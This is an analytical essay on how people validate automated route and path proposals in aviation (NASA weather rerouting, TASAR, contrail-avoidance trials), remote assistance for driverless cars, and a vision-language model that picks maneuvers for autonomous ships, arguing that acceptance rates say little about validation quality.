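### What happened to the accepted routes

NASA checked the accepted routes afterwards, but only for congestion. The analysis covered 83 routes, including 12 that staff had created without a proposal from DWR. It compared the congestion predicted along each accepted route with the congestion the aircraft met on the route it flew. There was no difference for 65 flights. If the other flights had followed their accepted routes, eight would have avoided a congested sector and ten would have entered one.

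Under the trial's ground rules, staff were not to accept routes with congestion less than 30 minutes ahead. Three of the 83 accepted routes broke that rule, and McNally and colleagues conclude that users took the congestion data into account. That may be right, but the analysis left out the routes that staff rejected or canceled. If DWR rarely proposed a route into nearby congestion, staff could have followed the rule on 80 of the 83 routes without looking at the congestion data.

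Most of the accepted routes were never flown, so the trial gives little evidence on the more important question of whether they would have stayed clear of the storms. McNally and colleagues could attribute only 11 flown reroutes to DWR in the three months, with a total saving of 78 minutes. One further flight offers some evidence. A coordinator accepted similar routes for four aircraft following each other west from Dallas, on a day when no dispatcher was available to request them. Controllers happened to give the third aircraft nearly the same route. It saved 7.6 minutes, and its track shows no sign that the pilots had to swerve around weather.

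In the later figures from Evans and colleagues, only 40% of the routes that dispatchers accepted, or about a quarter of those they reviewed, led to an observed saving within 30 minutes. Even then, controllers usually changed the route first. To look for a reason, Evans and colleagues examined how often aircraft had flown each route before. Familiarity seemed to matter little to the dispatchers, but it may have mattered to the controllers. A dispatcher could therefore judge a route correctly by everything on the screen and still send one that the controller wouldn't use unchanged.

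Slow approval also made good routes less useful. One user reported that a saving of 2.9 minutes had shrunk to 1.2 by the time the change took effect, and another could not get the picture to the dispatcher in time. NASA responded by letting the proposed route begin ahead of the aircraft, nominally by five minutes according to Evans and colleagues. A ship's display also needs to start the proposed route ahead of the vessel if the maneuver must be approved first.

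*Dynamic Weather Routes*, a summary of two years of testing, reports that the tool saved 3,290 flying minutes on 526 flights, or about six minutes each. In a slide presentation, McNally (2013) reports that the airline's flights saved 10% more on bad storm days when staff were using the tool than on those when they weren't. Nobody assigned those days at random, and staff may have used the tool more when they were less busy. The minutes saved also reflect the whole arrangement, including the software, the dispatcher and the controller, so they don't isolate the judgment of the person looking at the map.

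### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Borchers takes the ratio of seven acceptances to one rejection as a sign of the airline's confidence in DWR. It may well be one, but confidence and good validation are different things, and the arithmetic shows why the ratio can't establish the second. Let *b* be the share of proposals that are bad, *G* the share of good proposals that people reject, and *B* the share of bad proposals that they reject. Then

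share accepted = (1 − b) × (1 − G) + b × (1 − B)

A log from the field gives the left side. It doesn't give *b*, *G* or *B*, and one equation can't settle three unknowns. Suppose that staff give a verdict on 800 routes, accepting 700 and rejecting 100. All four of these cases fit the log:

| What might be true | Bad routes proposed | Bad routes rejected | Good routes rejected | Bad routes accepted |
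|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff judge perfectly | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff reject at random | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| Staff catch half the bad routes | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No route is bad | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The acceptance rate is 87.5% in every row. In the second row, staff reject one in eight good routes and one in eight bad routes, so their d′ is zero. In the last row, every rejection is a mistake, but a manager reading the log might take the 100 rejections as proof that staff were paying attention.

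A large share of easy proposals can also raise the rate. According to Borchers, most of the potential savings in 2013 came from direct routes in clear weather, where a dispatcher has fewer hazards to check. Routes around storms, where a mistake would matter, saved more per flight, about 15 minutes on average. Staff could correctly accept nearly all the easy routes, judge the difficult ones badly, and still have a high overall rate.

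Knowing *b* alone would help a good deal. If 200 of the 800 routes were bad and staff rejected only 100 routes in total, at least 100 bad ones got through. NASA could have estimated *b*, because it recorded the data behind every proposal and could replay any of them. Experienced controllers could have judged a sample of the accepted, rejected and canceled routes without knowing what the staff had decided. This would have been slow and somewhat subjective, but it would have made the log usable as evidence about validation.

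### Advice in the cockpit, and a randomized trial

NASA's Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests (TASAR) project gave pilots cockpit software that recommends route changes. Pilots decided whether to request a recommended change from air traffic control, which could grant or refuse it. *Alaska Airlines TASAR Operational Evaluation* (Henderson, Wing and Ballard, 2019) reports on the software's use aboard three Alaska Airlines Boeing 737s between July 2018 and April 2019.

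The published measures concern benefits. AVweb's *NASA Tests Flight Planning Software* reports that five of the first six flights with the software had route changes that saved time or fuel. Underwood and Ballard (2021), in *Environmental Benefits Assessment of the Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests Concept*, used data from the trial to estimate savings in fuel and emissions. The five-of-six figure doesn't measure how often crews accepted the software's advice, since the software may offer several changes on one flight and the crew may decline most of them. It also doesn't show whether pilots rejected advice they should have accepted, or accepted advice they should have rejected.

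A later trial with American Airlines came closer to measuring the quality of the plans. Google and the airline offered dispatchers routes meant to avoid contrails, the trails of ice cloud behind aircraft that add to warming. Particle.news' *Google-American Airlines Trial Finds AI Routing Slashes Contrails Without Extra Fuel*, a news aggregator's summary, describes more than 2,400 night flights to Europe between January and May 2025. Dispatchers were offered the alternative route for a randomly selected half of the flights and chose it for 112, about 9% of those with the offer.

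The flights that took the alternative left 62% fewer visible contrails. Across all flights offered it, including those that did not take it, the reduction was 11.6%. The second figure is more trustworthy because the offers were assigned at random, but dispatchers chose which flights took the alternative and may have picked those on which contrails were easy to avoid.

Despite the low acceptance rate, the researchers in this trial were able to determine whether the routes did what they were supposed to do. The low rate also doesn't show that the proposals were bad. According to R&D World, air traffic control, limits on routing and practical difficulties sometimes prevent crews from using such a route. It also quotes an American Airlines executive as saying that dispatchers and pilots had no trouble filing the alternative plans.

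### Remote help for driverless cars

Engineers distinguish remote driving, in which a person takes over responsibility for driving a car that can't continue by itself, from remote assistance, in which the person gives advice and the car remains in charge. A drawn path can be used for either, and the kind of help determines whether the person is checking the car or the car is checking the person.

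A European patent application by Waymo, the driverless-car company, covers the second kind. *User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions* (Winter and Nihalani, 2025) describes a screen that shows the road ahead of the car, with one or more proposed trajectories drawn in position relative to curbs, lane markings or traffic cones. The remote operator selects one, and the computer sends the car matching instructions. Colors can show the system's confidence in each trajectory. In some versions, the operator can also approve, reject or modify a strategy that the system recommends based on what worked for earlier vehicles at the same place.

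The most useful idea in the application is to let the operator correct the paths the car predicts for other road users. The screen can draw each path with a likelihood, such as 90% or 40%. If the operator changes or suppresses a prediction, the computer updates the proposed trajectories. In the worked crossing, an operator with this tool could correct the other ship's speed and watch the proposed turn change, which is better than rejecting the turn and having to devise another under pressure.

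However, a patent application sets out what a company wants to protect. It doesn't show whether Waymo's staff use such a screen, how often they accept its proposals or whether anyone has reviewed the trajectories they chose. Its stated aims are mostly about speed. It suggests that recommendations could let one person help more vehicles, sometimes before a car has stopped. Fewer options and quicker answers would make operators more productive, but might also make them less inclined to ask whether the right option is on the screen.

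The 2024 demonstration by Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, belongs to remote driving and reverses the roles. The operator proposes the path and the car checks it, in four steps:

1. The operator looks at the camera pictures and a detailed map, and clicks a series of points on the way to the goal. Software joins them with a smooth curve and works out a speed for every point.
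2. The car checks that it can follow the path and that the path is safe. If not, the operator has to draw another.
3. The operator reviews the path once more and approves or rejects it, in case the traffic has changed since she drew it.
4. The car follows the path while the operator watches. She can order an emergency stop at any time, and the car stops by itself if it loses the connection or detects a likely collision.

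The researchers tested path drawing at a public event on a German test track, with passengers on board. A driverless taxi stopped at a construction site and sent a request for help. One experienced operator guided it through 14 times, first seven times with a steering wheel and pedals and then seven times by drawing a path. All the runs succeeded. The drawn paths kept further from obstacles, needed six or seven points for about 60 meters, and gave a steadier speed. The average speeds were nearly the same, 4.3 km/h with drawn paths and 4.1 km/h with the wheel.

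The test used one operator and the same order every time, so practice could account for some of the difference. The test is also weak evidence about validation, because the operator approved paths she had drawn herself. If she had mistaken a low barrier for a painted line when placing the points, she would probably have made the same mistake when reviewing them. The car's own check was independent and could catch the barrier if the sensors detected it, but it couldn't take into account that a worker had waved the car toward the other side of the road.

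### What the draft code for autonomous ships asks for

Ship operators face more formal rules. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) quote the 2024 draft of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, and warn that it might still change. Under the draft, a ship's systems must detect whether they are still working in the conditions they were designed for. If the ship leaves those conditions, it must enter a planned fallback state and notify the crew and the operator. The operator must be able to override the automatic navigation at all times and take control immediately. The navigation system may not use or change the voyage plan without approval.

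These provisions require that the operator be told when something is wrong and have working controls. They don't specify how the operator learns the ship's next planned maneuver, so a designer could satisfy them with an alarm, a line of text and a joystick, without drawing a path.

The approval rule also does not cover short avoiding maneuvers. Christensen and colleagues treat these as separate from the voyage plan, so their ship can begin one without approval. This reading is reasonable, since a ship that waits for permission may act too late to avoid a collision. But it means that nobody has to approve in advance the maneuvers that leave the least time for checking.

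It is uncertain how quickly an operator could step in. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people supervising three vessels did worse than people supervising one, and whether they had 20 or 60 seconds affected how well they took over. A study of inland vessels suggests that takeovers can last more than 20 seconds even in simple situations, and a survey about ordinary merchant ships suggests several minutes. Autonomous vessels already operate in harbors and at sea, but their control centers still mostly assign one operator to each vessel.

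### A model that picks a line on the picture

Christensen and colleagues' system is meant to keep a vessel safe during that gap. It uses a vision-language model, an AI that takes in pictures and text and answers in text. The model may be able to recognize that a blue-and-white flag on a buoy means divers below, which ordinary collision avoidance can't do because it works from positions and speeds.

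After an alert, software takes one picture from the forward camera and identifies which parts are water. It draws and numbers up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water with some margin. The model receives this picture and returns the number of one path, or zero for holding position, plus a few words describing the scene, why it matters and what to do. The vessel then follows the chosen path at one knot without waiting for the operator's approval. The operator sees the choice and the reason beside a map, and can use a joystick at any time to nudge the vessel or take over completely.

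Before going to sea, the researchers estimated how many of the proposals were bad, which the airline trials had not done. At least 11 people looked at each of 40 harbor scenes containing divers' flags, people in the water, fires or warning signs, and marked every numbered choice they found acceptable. A choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them marked it.

| Method | Acceptable choice (95% interval) | One of the best choices (95% interval) |
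|---|---|---|
| Best model, majority of three answers | 68% (52–80%) | 48% (33–63%) |
| Always hold position | 45% (31–60%) | 38% (24–53%) |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% (35–65%) | 13% (5–26%) |

The model did better than the simple rules, though with 40 scenes the intervals overlap. The panel would not have accepted the model's choice in about 13 scenes. If operators had reviewed these 40 choices and accepted 35, the same 87.5% as in the airline example, they would have rejected only five, and at least eight unacceptable maneuvers would have gone ahead. These numbers are rough, because the panel judged still pictures and some of the choices it disliked may have been harmless, but it is clear that with *b* this high, a high acceptance rate would be evidence of poor validation.

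The models were also better at describing hazards than at picking the right path. The best scored about 0.87 out of 1 for describing the hazard, its meaning and a sensible response, as judged by another language model. Some answers recommended slowing down or keeping clear without having recognized the hazard, most often when it was a small flag or a distant swimmer. Such advice would suit almost any picture of a harbor, but an operator who reads "keep well clear, slow speed" beside a path could easily take it as a reason to trust the path.

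In a separate test on the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated the chosen paths for 60 seconds. On average, the vessel ended 3.5 meters further from the fire. It would have ended 4.3 meters closer if it had kept its course, and at the same distance if it had held position. Individual results ranged from 0.9 meters closer to 19.5 meters further away.

The sea trial consisted of five runs in a sheltered Norwegian harbor with a small research vessel and a flag marking divers. The researchers raised each alert by hand. The model took about 30 seconds to respond, the vessel began to follow the chosen path, and then an operator on shore took over and brought it to the dock. In the run that Christensen and colleagues describe in detail, the model detected the flag to starboard and selected a path up the middle of the channel.

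Taking over was part of the procedure, so these runs don't provide an acceptance rate. They show that the sequence from alert to path to operator works on a real vessel, and that 30 seconds is a long wait. A faster model took about seven seconds on the harbor scenes, but its choice was acceptable in 60% of them, compared with 68% for the slower model.

During the same five sessions, the operators said aloud what they were thinking, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. The operators had to look back and forth between the map, which showed the chosen path, and the camera view, which showed the harbor. They asked for the camera view to show the path, a recommended corridor, and the hazard's distance and bearing. They preferred short phrases to dense text, and needed a constant, obvious sign of whether they or the automation had control.

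They also wanted to know when the system had last seen the hazard. The model chooses a path once, from a single picture, so that picture may be half a minute old by the time the path appears on the screen. A diver could have surfaced in the meantime without changing the displayed path.
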